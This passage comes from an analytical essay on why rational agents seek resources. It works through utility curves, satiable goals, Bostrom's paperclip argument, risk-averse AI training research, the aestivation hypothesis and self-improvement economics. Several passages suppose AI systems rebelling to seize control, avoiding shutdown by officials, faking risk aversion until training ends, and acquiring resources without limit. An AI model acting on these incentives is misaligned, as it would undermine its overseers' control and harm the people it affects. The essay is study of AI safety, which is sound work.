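∂F/∂r1 = ∂F/∂r2 = ... = ∂F/∂rn = λ

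By the Resource Balance Principle, every part has the same marginal value at the best division, meaning that one more unit would add the same expected utility in any of them. This shared value, λ, is also the marginal value of the resource to the agent as a whole. If R grows slightly, utility rises at the rate λ whichever part gets the extra, so λ is the slope of V.

Suppose the chess robot has 100 units of memory to divide between a library of openings and a library of endgames. An openings library of r1 units adds 4√r1 expected wins, and an endgame library of r2 units adds 2√r2. The marginal values, 2/√r1 and 1/√r2, are equal when r1 is four times r2, so the robot should give 80 units to openings and 20 to endgames.

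Wins from openings = 4 × √80 = 35.8

Wins from endgames = 2 × √20 = 8.9

The total is 44.7 wins, compared with 42.4 from an equal split and 40 from giving all the memory to openings. The marginal value of memory is 1/√20, or about 0.22 wins per unit, which is the most the robot would give up for one more unit.

For these two libraries, V(R) is √(20R), which keeps rising however large R becomes, so the robot can always use more memory. But the marginal value of a unit of memory falls from 0.22 wins at 100 units to 0.11 at 400 and 0.02 at 10,000. If gathering each extra unit took time and effort worth 0.3 wins, the robot would stop at about 56 units. An agent can therefore satisfy premise 3 at every level of resources and still reach a point where premise 4 fails and it has no reason to gather more.

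Omohundro applied the principle to the sizes of an animal's organs. A larger heart pumps more blood and larger lungs take in more air, but both take up space in the chest. If a little more space would help the animal more when given to the heart than to the lungs, the lungs are too big. He thought the same rule governed how a company divides money among its departments and which concepts in a language deserve short words.

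He also used it to explain what a rational agent would remember. In this theory, a memory is valuable only because it may improve later decisions, so its value depends on how likely the agent is to need it and how much it would help. If knowing how tigers behave has a one in a thousand chance of saving an agent from a loss of 5,000 units of utility, that memory is worth 5 units, as much as one that has an even chance of saving the agent 10. Omohundro expected an agent to store its most valuable memories in full, compress less valuable ones, merge others into a general model and forget the rest.

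Thinking also uses resources, so the agent has to ration it. It could think about what to do, about how much to think, about how much to think about that, and so on without end. Omohundro argued that this regress stops by itself, because at some point acting has a higher expected utility than thinking further, and the agent acts. A perfect agent would stop at that point, but an ordinary one would have to estimate when it had reached it, and making the estimate also takes time.

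### When marginal values shouldn't be equal

The Resource Balance Principle works well when each part of an agent has diminishing returns, so that every additional unit helps less than the one before. With increasing returns, the division that satisfies the principle can be the worst one instead of the best. Suppose two research projects each produce r²/100 units of utility from r units of computing power, and the agent has 100 units. If it splits them equally, both projects have the same marginal value, 1, as the principle requires, and together they produce 50 units of utility. If it puts everything into one project, it gets 100. Any unequal split produces more than the equal one. An agent that checked only whether small shifts changed its utility much might mistake the equal split for the best one.

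With increasing returns, an agent's incentive to gather resources grows as it acquires more. If V(R) = R²/100, one more unit is worth about 2 to an agent that has 100 units, and about 4 to an agent that has 200. Real production often has increasing returns over some range. For example, half a spaceship is not much use to the chess robot, so the parts that complete it are worth far more than the first parts.

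Indivisible units cause a different problem. Suppose the robot's memory comes in two modules of 50 units, and it can't divide a module between its libraries. Its best choice is one module for each, which gives 42.4 wins. The marginal values are then 0.28 for openings and 0.14 for endgames, but moving the whole endgame module to openings would reduce its wins to 40. With indivisible units, the agent therefore has to compare whole arrangements. The marginal value of one unit can also understate the value of a larger amount. To a robot with 20 units of electricity, one more unit is worth nothing, but ten more would run the third computer and win five more games.

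Sometimes the best amount for a part is zero. Suppose the robot replaces its endgame library with a collection of chess memoirs that adds 0.1 wins per unit of memory. The openings library still has a marginal value of 0.2 wins per unit after receiving all 100 units, so the memoirs get no space. Economists call this a corner solution. The rule then has to be weaker. All parts that receive something have the same marginal value, and no part that receives nothing would have a higher one.

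These exceptions don't affect the definition of V(R), since a best division exists even when it can't be found by equalizing marginal values. But they make the shape of V less predictable. It might be flat, jump, rise steeply and go flat again. An agent with such a curve would want particular amounts of a resource and have little interest in the amounts between them.

### How much computing power is worth having

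The curve for computing power shows the expected utility of the best possible machine at each level of computing power, for a fixed goal and environment. Omohundro held that the curve starts above zero if a machine can gain some utility by repeating one action forever. In his view, it never falls, because the machine can leave spare computing power idle, and it goes flat once the machine is fully rational.

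Omohundro thought the curve would usually be concave between those ends, rising quickly at first and then more slowly. A little computing power lets a machine respond to the main features of its environment, like where the food is, while adding the same amount to a sophisticated machine only refines its behaviour. This is plausible as a general tendency, but he didn't prove it, and there are probably exceptions. For example, if a machine needs a certain amount of memory to hold a model of its world, half of that amount may be of little use.

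Omohundro's slides show one curve for a simple environment and another for a complex one, along with the cost of computing power in units of utility. A designer should add computing power until the slope of the curve equals the cost of an additional unit. The table gives an invented example in which each unit of computing power costs 1.5 units of utility.

| Units of computing power | Simple environment: utility | After costs | Complex environment: utility | After costs |
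|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 9 | 7.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 7.0 | 8 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 10 | 5.5 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 4.0 | 11 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 11 | 3.5 |

In the simple environment the best choice is one unit, and in the complex environment it is three. Omohundro used this reasoning to explain why insects survive alongside much cleverer mammals. If an animal's way of life is simple enough, a bigger brain isn't worth the food it needs. The best machine in each column stops one unit short of full rationality, where the curve goes flat, because the last improvement isn't worth the resources it would take.

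Omohundro's own examples therefore include agents that have no use for more computing power, such as a machine that only ever has to move left towards its food. But most environments are far more complicated, and exact calculation soon becomes impossible in them, so an agent could gain from extra computing power for a very long time. An agent that has no use for more computing power might also still need other resources. For example, a fully rational chess robot couldn't improve its decisions with another processor, but it might need electricity to play more games.

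### When an agent can't ignore a surplus

The claim that more resources never hurt assumes free disposal, meaning that an agent can discard any surplus at no cost. This assumption sometimes fails, for example with free energy, one of Omohundro's four resources. Stopping and restarting a large power station can cost so much that, when demand is low, its operators would rather pay customers to take the electricity.

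Upkeep has a similar effect. If maintaining each unit of memory takes away a tenth of a win, the robot whose memory adds √(20R) wins has a net gain of √(20R) − 0.1R. This is 34.7 wins at 100 units, peaks at 50 wins at 500 units, and falls to zero at 2,000 units, where upkeep cancels everything the memory adds. If the robot could scrap memory without losing any wins, it would keep 500 units and get rid of the rest, so V would stay at 50. V falls only if the robot has to keep maintaining memory it doesn't want or has to pay someone to take it away.

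Large holdings may also attract attention. Suppose the robot wins 90 of its 100 games with two computers that nobody minds. With a thousand computers it would win 99, but there is a one in five chance that alarmed officials would shut it down before it played. Its expected number of wins would be 0.8 × 99, or about 79. Switching off the extra computers wouldn't help if the officials objected to the robot owning them at all. The robot would need to give them up, and the officials would need to know that it had.

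A resource can also harm its owner by giving it another option. Suppose a rival is thinking of seizing the robot's power supply. In a fight, the rival would lose more than the supply is worth, and the robot would lose 10 wins. If this is the robot's only source of power, it will fight, since it can't play without electricity. The rival can predict this and stays away. But if the robot also owns a small generator, it would lose only 5 wins by giving up the main supply, so it won't fight. The rival can predict that too, so it seizes the supply, and the robot ends up 5 wins worse off for owning the generator. To prevent this, the robot would have to destroy the generator where the rival could see, because just leaving it switched off makes no difference.

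An agent can gain by destroying its own property, even in an ordinary market. Robert Aumann and Bezalel Peleg described an economy with two traders and two goods. Alice starts with 20 units of one good, Bob starts with 10 units of the other, and they trade at market prices. Alice ends up with 4 units of her own good and 2 of Bob's. If she throws away half of her stock before the market opens, she ends up with 5 of each, because her good is scarcer and each unit now buys one unit of Bob's good instead of an eighth of one. Storing the surplus in a warehouse wouldn't achieve this, because she would want to sell it at the new price. Omohundro's slides list agents that want to destroy their resources as an example of irrationality. He had in mind agents whose goal is destruction, but Alice has normal preferences and destroys her goods to get more of what she wants.

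In most of these cases, the proof still works if the agent can destroy or give away its surplus with little loss, in time, and in full view of anyone whose behaviour depends on it. Discarding the surplus is then one of the plans available with R′, so V(R′) can't be lower than V(R). This condition is more demanding than being able to leave the surplus unused, so an agent with no use for a resource might do better to refuse it at the start.

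Finally, an agent's goal might penalise holding resources. Omohundro set aside agents that only want to use up what they have, calling them perverse and irrelevant to practical technology, but a designer could have good reasons to want a machine that uses few resources. If the chess robot's utility function subtracted 0.3 wins for every unit of memory it owned, it would stop at about 56 units, just as it would if it had to give up 0.3 wins to get each unit. At the Singularity Summit, Omohundro mentioned goals with built-in limits on resource use, but thought that systems with such goals would always be under some pressure to get more. Owning a 57th unit would lower the penalised robot's utility, but more memory would still help it win games, so it has a reason to look for memory that the penalty doesn't cover, for example by renting it.

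## How much is enough: the shape of the goal

Premise 4 of the argument says that the gain from getting more resources exceeds the cost of getting them. If an attempt might go wrong, the cost includes that risk. Suppose an agent holds R units of a resource and could get G more, but with probability p the attempt fails and leaves it with only L units. Trying also costs C in units of utility, perhaps because it takes time away from chess. The agent tries if

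(1 − p) × V(R + G) + p × V(L) − C > V(R)

This is the acquisition condition. The agent's goal affects it through the shape of V, so two agents with different goals can face the same odds and make opposite decisions.

### The same offer to two agents

Two hypothetical agents each hold 100 units of resources and can get 10 more, with a 0.1 per cent risk of losing everything as the only drawback. One agent makes a paperclip from each unit and values every paperclip equally, so its goal is linear in resources and V(R) = R. The other has a single parcel to deliver, and every 10 units it spends on spare vehicles and better maps halve the chance of failure. Its V is the probability that the parcel arrives, 1 − 0.5^(R/10). This goal is satiable, meaning that a limited amount of resources can achieve it almost completely.

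Paperclip agent, if it declines: 100

Paperclip agent, if it accepts: 0.999 × 110 = 109.89

Parcel agent, if it declines: 1 − 0.5^10 = 0.9990

Parcel agent, if it accepts: 0.999 × (1 − 0.5^11) = 0.9985

The paperclip agent accepts and the parcel agent declines. Success would improve the parcel agent's chances by only 0.0005, while failure would make it lose almost everything it cares about. If the risk were zero, the parcel agent would accept too, because 0.9995 is better than 0.9990. It prefers more resources to fewer, but it won't risk much to get them.

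The table compares these agents with three others. It shows the maximum risk an agent with 100 units would accept of losing everything, first to gain 10 more units and then to gain an unlimited amount.

| Goal | V(R) | For 10 more units | For unlimited resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | R | 9.1% | Any risk short of certain loss |
| Diminishing, with no ceiling | √R | 4.7% | Any risk short of certain loss |
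| Bounded, with a distant ceiling | 1 − 0.5^(R/1,000,000,000) | 9.1% | 99.99999% |
| Bounded and satiable | 1 − 0.5^(R/10) | 0.049% | 0.098% |
| Complete at 100 units | R up to 100, then flat | None | None |

A bounded goal puts a ceiling on an agent's utility, but the ceiling makes the agent cautious only if the agent is already close to it. An agent far below its ceiling treats 10 more units almost exactly as the paperclip agent does. The parcel agent is so close to its ceiling that it would refuse a 0.1 per cent risk even if the prize were the whole universe.

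Every curve except the straight line has a concave stretch, where it gets flatter as it rises. On that stretch, losing 10 units lowers utility more than gaining 10 units raises it, so the agent turns down an even bet. Economists call this risk aversion. It comes entirely from the shape of the curve, so an agent can be risk-averse without fearing risk or departing from expected utility.

An agent with a satiable goal can still be bold when it has little to lose. With only 10 units, the parcel agent would accept up to a one in three risk of losing them to get 10 more. With 100 units, it would accept the same risk of losing 10 to get 10 more. It declined the original offer because all 100 units were at stake.

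### Diminishing returns and diminishing value

V can flatten for two different reasons. An agent may find it harder and harder to turn resources into the thing it values, or it may value each additional one of those things less. If f(R) is the amount that it can produce with R, and u is the utility of that amount, then

V(R) = u(f(R))

The chess robot whose memory adds √(20R) wins has diminishing returns in production. It values its hundredth win as much as its first, but each extra unit of memory adds fewer wins than the one before. For a robot that loses interest in chess after 50 wins, the product itself has diminishing value, even if the robot could easily win more.

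The difference matters because an agent can often escape diminishing returns in production. One robot with 100 units of memory gets 44.7 wins. If it instead built three copies of itself and gave each of the four machines 25 units, they would get 22.4 wins each, or 89.4 in total, assuming the extra bodies cost nothing and there were enough opponents. A bigger fleet could turn more memory into wins at the same rate, so V would become roughly linear. A self-improving agent has good reason to look for inventions like this. The robot that stops caring after 50 wins has no use for the fleet, however much technology improves.

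Increasing returns in production can also cancel out the concavity of a utility function. Suppose an agent can make R²/100 paperclips from R units of resources, because large factories are more efficient, and its utility is the square root of the number of paperclips. Then the utility of having R units is V(R) = R/10, a straight line. This agent cares less about each additional paperclip but is as willing to gamble with its resources as the paperclip agent in the example. To predict how strongly it will seek resources, we need to know what it can do with them as well as what it values.

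### Thirty-two paperclips

Bostrom argued that an agent could go on gathering resources without limit even if its goal had a definite end, such as making 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification, so it can use more resources to check, and then to check again. Its expected utility is the probability that it has succeeded, which keeps rising towards 1 with each check instead of levelling off after 32 paperclips, like the parcel agent's.

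Bostrom specified that the argument holds only if checking has no relevant downside and no other action has higher expected utility. Without that condition, the argument fails. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the agent made a mistake, and each inspection has a 90% chance of finding and correcting any mistake that remains. The first inspection raises the probability of success by 0.0009, the next by 0.00009, then 0.000009 and 0.0000009. If each inspection lowers utility by a millionth of a unit, the agent stops after three.

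But the agent will stop making inspections only if they have a downside it cares about. An agent that values only its 32 paperclips doesn't mind using electricity or inconveniencing people. Using up resources won't stop it either, because it can spend 5 units to get 10 and have more for inspections than before. It cares only about downsides that make success less likely, like the chance that an inspector bends a paperclip or that somebody notices the growing warehouse of testing equipment and shuts the operation down. Designers could subtract a little utility for every inspection, and this penalty could be tiny because the benefits of inspections shrink so fast. The agent would then stop making inspections, although it might spend resources on some other form of reassurance that the designers forgot to penalise.

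A reader's comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, proposed training AI systems to have diminishing marginal utility to prevent endless re-checking. That isn't enough on its own. The 32-paperclip agent's marginal utility already falls tenfold with each inspection, but the agent never stops checking if doing so uses up nothing it values.

Bostrom also expected resources to become easier to get as technology improved. An agent that could build a self-copying space probe might colonise much of the observable universe after one successful launch, assuming that nobody lived there. Even very small benefits could then justify gathering more resources. He suggested that the agent might use them to add computing power for planning and to keep strengthening its defences.

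The need to defend resources is a particular problem for the idea that satiable goals make agents harmless, because doing nothing may also be risky. Suppose the parcel agent has a 1 per cent chance of losing everything to thieves, and could cut this to 0.5 per cent by getting 10 more units and spending them on guards. The attempt still carries a 0.1 per cent risk of losing everything.

Doing nothing: 0.99 × 0.9990 = 0.9890

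Getting guards: 0.999 × 0.995 × 0.9990 = 0.9930

The agent now accepts the risk that it refused before. A concave utility curve makes it choose the safer course, which is sometimes to gather resources.

### Limits on the goal and on the search

Designers might limit a goal to a particular place, but that wouldn't limit where the agent looks for resources. According to Bostrom, an agent that cared only about its home planet would still have reasons to gather resources from the rest of the cosmos, because it could use them to plan for the planet and protect it.

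A deadline does more to limit resource gathering. If the chess robot's goal counts only games played before Friday, an asteroid mine that would open next year is useless to it. Every hour it spends looking for hardware is also an hour it could spend playing, so the search takes time away from the games that count. The deadline doesn't rule out stealing a computer on Tuesday, though, if the theft is quick.

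Omohundro warns that agents with built-in limits on resource use would still have an incentive to get more. This is convincing when the limit is added to an open-ended goal, as with the robot that rents memory to avoid a penalty for owning it. With a satiable goal, the incentive is only as strong as the remaining gain, which for the parcel agent at 100 units is less than a thousandth of its maximum utility. Some incentive may always remain, but a very small risk or inconvenience can outweigh it.

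Another approach keeps the agent's goal but changes how it chooses. The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for accepting any option that is good enough, without looking for the best. The chess robot expects 60 wins if it plays at once and 66 if it first tries to get a second computer. If it is satisfied with 55 wins, both plans are acceptable, and we can't predict which it will follow unless we know how it picks among acceptable plans. If it requires 65 wins, only the plan to get the computer is acceptable.

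Satisficing also may not last in an agent that can redesign itself. A successor that always looks for the best plan might well produce 55 wins, so a satisficing robot could choose to build one. A related proposal is the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the best few per cent of some set of ordinary actions, so that it rarely does anything extreme. How to train one is "an open problem", according to a comment in Forethought's newsletter.

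### Training systems to want less

Recent research has tried to give language models curves like the parcel agent's. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley, who criticised the coherence theorems, and the philosopher William MacAskill propose training AI systems to have the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the system's wealth in dollars and α measures how risk-averse it is. With α = 0.01, every additional $69 halves the distance to the ceiling. Suppose a system has goals that its developers didn't intend, and thinks a rebellion would have a 50 per cent chance of winning it the universe. If it were indifferent to risk, the developers would have to offer it more than half the universe to cooperate. With the concave curve, a payment of about $394 is enough, even if the system thinks there is only a 51 per cent chance that they will pay.

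Making a system more risk-averse can make it behave worse. Thornley and MacAskill note that if α were too high, the system would rather steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success than cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394. It would avoid large gambles but seize small amounts whenever it could do so safely. They also concede that their systems would still prefer more resources to fewer, and that it might be better to build systems that didn't care about acquiring resources at all. They think that would be very hard because so many training tasks reward getting resources, so they propose shaping the drive to acquire them instead.

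Thornley and MacAskill doubt that a self-improving system would edit such an odd-looking preference out of itself, because the preference satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and nobody can exploit it with the usual money pumps. Some risk-averse agents would refuse a single bet but accept a long series of them, which gives them a reason to act as if they were indifferent to risk. But an agent with this utility function that dislikes each of several independent bets also dislikes taking all of them together, so it lacks that reason. These are good reasons to think that a system with this preference would keep it through self-improvement, but they don't make a system more likely to acquire it in the first place.

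Thornley and MacAskill are "cautiously optimistic" on that question, because the function is simple, many different values of α would work, and trainers can easily check which gamble the function favours. One of their methods is to offer a system real choices, such as $4 for certain or a 50% chance of $10, train it to choose as the function requires, and then let it spend what it wins. The main difficulty is that developers can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world, so they have to train it on small gambles and hope that it will treat enormous ones the same way. A system with ambitious goals might also pretend to be risk-averse until training is over.

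*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether caution learned from small gambles carries over to astronomically large ones. Before training, the language model Qwen3-8B chose the safe option in 2 per cent of the astronomical cases. After training on low stakes, it did so in about 70 per cent with the two best methods and 39 per cent with the weakest. A system that gambles in three cases out of ten would probably gamble within its first few opportunities. The paper concludes that the trained caution isn't consistent enough for a reliable failsafe.

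In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) described the desired character to models instead of showing them correct answers. They wrote short first-person descriptions of an agent for which money has steeply diminishing value and trained four models to answer as if those descriptions were always in their instructions. The target was α = 0.01, so a model should prefer a certain $40 to an even chance of $100, but prefer a 75 per cent chance of $600 to a certain $5.

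Dhoot and colleagues then changed the form of the questions, for example by making the model act through a software tool or by placing the decision within a longer task. For both Qwen models, the best version chose correctly in at least 90 per cent of these cases, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for versions trained directly on gambles. For the two Gemma models, training directly on gambles worked at least as well. The larger Gemma model became too cautious on every question that tested its risk aversion, and all four models developed a stronger preference for immediate reward. The researchers call the method promising, but leave open whether the resulting preferences are coherent enough for anyone to bargain with the models. The test questions also involve imaginary money, and a model's choices with an imaginary bank balance of $70,000 may not predict what it would do with real resources.

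Ordinary training may already push models in this direction. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse in economic decisions. They see benefits in this but caution that it can also discourage worthwhile risks.

Developers could also look for satiable preferences that a system already has. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (Redwood Research, March 2026) compares these to hunger, which makes people dangerous mainly when they can't get food honestly. Developers can give a system that wants a high score on each task that score, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. If they provide 99 per cent of what it could want, and it is 95 per cent confident that they will continue, it gains from trying to seize control only if its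 chance of success is above 94 per cent. Redwood Research doesn't expect this to work on systems vastly more powerful than humanity, which could be that confident of success.

The proposal also depends on the system having no ambitious preferences alongside the modest ones, because even a very weak one can change its choices. If the parcel agent gets an extra 0.0001 of utility for every unit it holds, the extra term supplies about 1 per cent of its utility at 100 units. Declining the original offer is then worth 1.0090 and accepting it is worth 1.0095, so the agent accepts. It would even stake everything on a one in fifty chance of getting a million units. Near the ceiling of its satiable goal, the agent has almost nothing left to gain from that goal, so the small linear term determines its choice.

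## Saving, growing and self-improvement as investments

In the examples so far, each attempt to get resources is a single gamble. But an agent can also use resources to make more resources, as a company does when it invests its profits in a new factory. It then has to decide when to stop accumulating resources and start converting them into whatever it values. It can also use some of them to improve its own design, which leaves it with fewer resources now but makes the rest more productive.

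### When to stop saving

Suppose that an agent's utility is linear in resources, and that it will turn everything it has into paperclips at a time of its own choosing. It has two reasons not to wait too long. It may discount the future, meaning that it values a paperclip made next year slightly less than one made today. There is also some chance each year that it will lose everything to an accident, a thief or a shutdown. Let R(t) be its holdings after t years, d its yearly discount rate and h its yearly risk of loss. Seen from today, converting everything in year t is worth

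R(t) × e^(−(d + h)t)

This value keeps rising for as long as

R′(t) / R(t) > d + h

The left side is the growth rate of the agent's holdings. The agent should therefore wait while that rate exceeds its discount rate plus its yearly risk of loss, and convert when the two are equal.

If an agent's holdings grew by 5 per cent a year forever, and discounting and risk together came to 3 per cent a year, the agent would never make a paperclip, because waiting one more year would always be better. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) call this the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge" in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*.

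Growth at a constant percentage can't go on forever in a physical world, though. If an agent spreads outwards in every direction at a constant speed, through space of roughly uniform density, the radius of its territory grows in proportion to time, so the volume and the matter inside it grow with the cube of time. If R(t) = t³, the growth rate is 3/t, which is 30 per cent in year 10, 6 per cent in year 50 and 3 per cent in year 100. With discount and risk totalling 3 per cent a year, the agent does best to convert in year 100.

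| Year of conversion | Holdings | Value seen from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 125,000 | 27,900 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 49,800 |
| 150 | 3,375,000 | 37,500 |
| 200 | 8,000,000 | 19,800 |

If the agent were more patient and safer, so that discount and risk came to 0.3 per cent, the best date to start making paperclips would be year 1,000, when it would hold a thousand times as much. It would make none before then, and an observer would find it hard to distinguish from an agent collecting matter to build telescopes.

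For goals that aren't linear, the agent has to compare d + h with the growth rate of V instead of that of its holdings. An agent whose utility is the square root of its resources would convert in year 50 of the same expansion. The parcel agent, whose chance of success is 1 − 0.5^(R/10), can stop much sooner. Suppose its holdings grow by 5 per cent a year, it doesn't discount the future, and it has a 1 per cent yearly risk of losing everything. With 10 units it waits, because another year would raise its chance of delivering the parcel from 50 to nearly 52 per cent. At about 38 units the gain from another year no longer outweighs the risk, so it sends the parcel.

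### Goals that need steady use

An agent with certain goals can't save all its resources for later. Suppose a machine has to heat a hospital. If it saves all its fuel for a year, the patients will be cold that winter, and twice as much heat the next winter won't make up for it.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) use a utility function that can describe such a goal. The agent gets between 0 and 1 unit of utility at each time step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1. Its total utility can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is about 33 if γ is 0.97. No step can contribute more than its share of that maximum, however much the agent has saved.

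If the heating machine has 100 units of resources that grow by 5 per cent a year, it can heat the hospital fully forever by using the 5 units of growth each year. Any resources beyond 100 units are useful only as a reserve. With 50 units, it could heat the hospital at half strength forever, heat it fully and run out in about 14 years, or provide no heat for about 14 years until it has 100 units and then heat it fully forever.

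Suppose that half the heat is worth half as much, and that discount and risk total 2 per cent a year. The half-strength plan is then worth 25 years of full heating, the plan that runs out is worth 12 and the saving plan is worth 38. If discount and risk total 8 per cent, the plan that runs out is the best of the three. So the machine follows the same timing rule as the paperclip agent, but only until it has 100 units. If a little heat prevents most of the harm, as it probably would in a hospital, the machine has even less reason to save.

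### Early starts and very long waits

An agent with an open-ended goal has a reason to gather resources early, even if it plans to convert them very late. If the expanding agent starts ten years late and still converts in year 100, it will have 27 per cent less to convert. A competitor may also have taken the matter the agent would have reached in those ten years. Sandberg and his co-authors argue that early civilisations could colonise a larger volume of space and pre-empt later ones. The expansion of the universe is also carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so an agent that starts later can reach fewer of them.

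To explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens, Sandberg and his co-authors suggested that advanced civilisations might have gathered resources long ago and gone to sleep until the universe is colder before using them. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals aestivate, or sleep through the hot months. Their argument assumes that nearly all goals benefit from more resources and that the amount of computation an agent can do is a good measure of how much value it can create.

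The reason for waiting comes from the energy cost of erasing a bit, the smallest unit of information. According to Landauer's limit, a computer that erases one bit must give off at least

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the heat. Computers can in principle avoid using this energy in most of their calculations by making every step reversible. But they still have to erase bits to correct errors and reuse memory, so any civilisation that computes for long enough will run out of energy.

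The coldest surroundings available are usually the background radiation that fills space, now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero. At that temperature, one joule can erase up to about 3.5 × 10^22 bits. The radiation cools as the universe expands, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a minimum of roughly 2.7 × 10^−30 degrees above absolute zero. One joule could then erase about 4 × 10^52 bits, or 10^30 times as many. Because the temperature then stops falling, the agent has a reason to stop waiting, which solves the paradox of the postponed splurge.

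Sandberg and colleagues calculated that, on this reckoning, the mass of the Earth could power more computation in the far future than the observable universe could if a civilisation burned it today. Waiting could therefore replace much of the need to gather resources. They mention that civilisations with bounded goals might stay at home and wait, but they consider this risky if more expansive civilisations are around.

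Under the timing rule, an agent should wait only if its discount rate and its yearly risk of loss add up to less than the rate at which the temperature falls, which on the paper's figures is only about one part in 20 billion a year. With a risk of loss of one in a billion a year, its chance of surviving for 1.4 trillion years would be about one in 10^608, far too low for a 10^30-fold gain to make up for. Sandberg and colleagues reply that mature civilisations would have eliminated most dangers and could pause their minds, so the wait would seem to take no time. Pausing would deal with impatience, but others could still take a paused civilisation's resources.

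Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, object to the physics. Erasing a bit moves entropy (disorder) from the computer to somewhere else. Sandberg and colleagues implicitly assumed that this entropy must go into the background radiation, where the energy required depends on the temperature. But the present universe is full of objects that are out of balance with one another, such as hot stars and cold planets, and these can absorb entropy too.

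Suppose an agent has a hot object and a cold one. It can run an engine on the heat that flows between them, use the engine to erase bits, and put the entropy into the cold object. It can continue until both objects are at the same temperature. The total number of bits it can erase is

(S_max − S) / ln 2

where S is the entropy of the two objects at the start and S_max is their entropy once they have reached the same temperature, both in units of k. The temperature of the background radiation doesn't appear in this formula, so if the agent never uses the radiation, it gains nothing by waiting for it to cool.

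Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting is worthwhile only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every imbalance within that matter. Even then, it could postpone the wait by enclosing some of the background radiation in insulated containers. As the radiation outside cooled, each new container would be colder than the last, and the civilisation could exploit the temperature difference. Building containers takes matter, so the cooling of the universe gives a civilisation another reason to take control of as much matter as possible, even matter it could not otherwise use.

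Their objection removes the main reason for sleeping but strengthens the case for gathering. They caution that their model is crude, and that both sides' conclusions might fail because only a finite amount of radiation is within reach. Neither side's argument affects an agent like the parcel agent, which would finish long before the universe's temperature changed noticeably.

### Buying a better design

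Self-improvement fits the same framework. It is a purchase with a one-time cost and a lasting benefit. Suppose an upgrade costs c units of resources and increases what the agent can do with each remaining unit by a fraction a. The agent gains if

(R − c) × (1 + a) > R

which means that the most it should pay is R × a / (1 + a). With 100 units, an upgrade that raises efficiency by 25 per cent is worth up to 20 units, because 80 units used 25 per cent more efficiently do the work of 100. With 1,000 units the same upgrade would be worth up to 200. Resources and self-improvement therefore reinforce each other: the more an agent has, the more it gains from using it well.

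The benefit is larger still if the upgrade makes the agent's holdings grow faster. Raising their growth rate from 5 to 6 per cent a year would leave the agent with 2.7 times as much after a century as it would otherwise have, so the upgrade would be worth up to 63 per cent of what it owns. Such an upgrade is also worth more the earlier the agent buys it.

Often the agent can choose how much to spend. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, by the economist Joshua Gans, describes an AI that looks for ways to make paperclips out of a wider range of materials. If it spends θ units of resources on this research, it can extract r(θ) units in total, which leaves r(θ) − θ for paperclips. As with computing power, it should keep spending until the last unit spent adds only one unit to the total, which happens when r′(θ) = 1. If r(θ) were 100 + 10√θ, for example, it should spend 25 units,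 which would leave 125 for paperclips. Spending 36 would leave 124.

So far these sums assume that the improved agent will still make paperclips. Suppose the 25 per cent upgrade costs 10 units, and that there is a probability p that the successor pursues some other goal and makes no paperclips at all. The upgraded agent has 90 units that do the work of 112.5, so the upgrade is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × 112.5 > 100

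The upgrade stops being worthwhile if p exceeds 11 per cent. The parcel agent would be far more careful, because the same upgrade would raise its chance of delivery only from 0.9990 to 0.9996. It would refuse if the successor had more than about a 0.06 per cent chance of abandoning the parcel.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

A better-designed agent might also be better at designing agents. I. J. Good's prediction of an intelligence explosion depended on this, but he didn't say how large the effect would be. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how much further an agent can improve by using the gains from one improvement to find the next.

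He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron could split an atom and release more neutrons. The pile's behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. A reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. In Fermi's pile k was only 1.0006, but the reaction still doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut it down.

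Yudkowsky describes three possibilities for self-improving AI:

- If k is below 1, each improvement leads to a smaller one and progress levels off. This could happen if every further step in performance took exponentially more computing power. A million copies of a brilliant mathematician might then achieve only slightly more than one.
- If k is slightly above 1, growth is exponential but fairly steady, as it has been in the world economy. AI systems gradually do more of the work, and no single system accounts for much of the progress.
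- If k is far above 1, and each round is quick, the first system to reach that point rapidly leaves everybody else behind.

The speed of each round matters as well as k. Fermi's reaction was slow because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out after a delay, and without them k would have been below 1. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI would likewise improve much more slowly if it had to build a chip factory before each improvement than if it only had to rewrite its software.

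The same difference shows up in the agent's budget. Suppose that every upgrade costs 10 units and that the first three would raise efficiency by 25, 15 and 9 per cent. An agent with 100 units should buy the first two and stop, because the third would use an eighth of its remaining resources for a 9 per cent gain. Now suppose that each upgrade raises efficiency by 25 per cent and also makes the agent 25 per cent more efficient at finding the next upgrade. The first costs 10 units, the second 8, the third 6.4, and so on. All the upgrades it could ever buy would cost 50 units in total:

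10 + 8 + 6.4 + ... = 10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50

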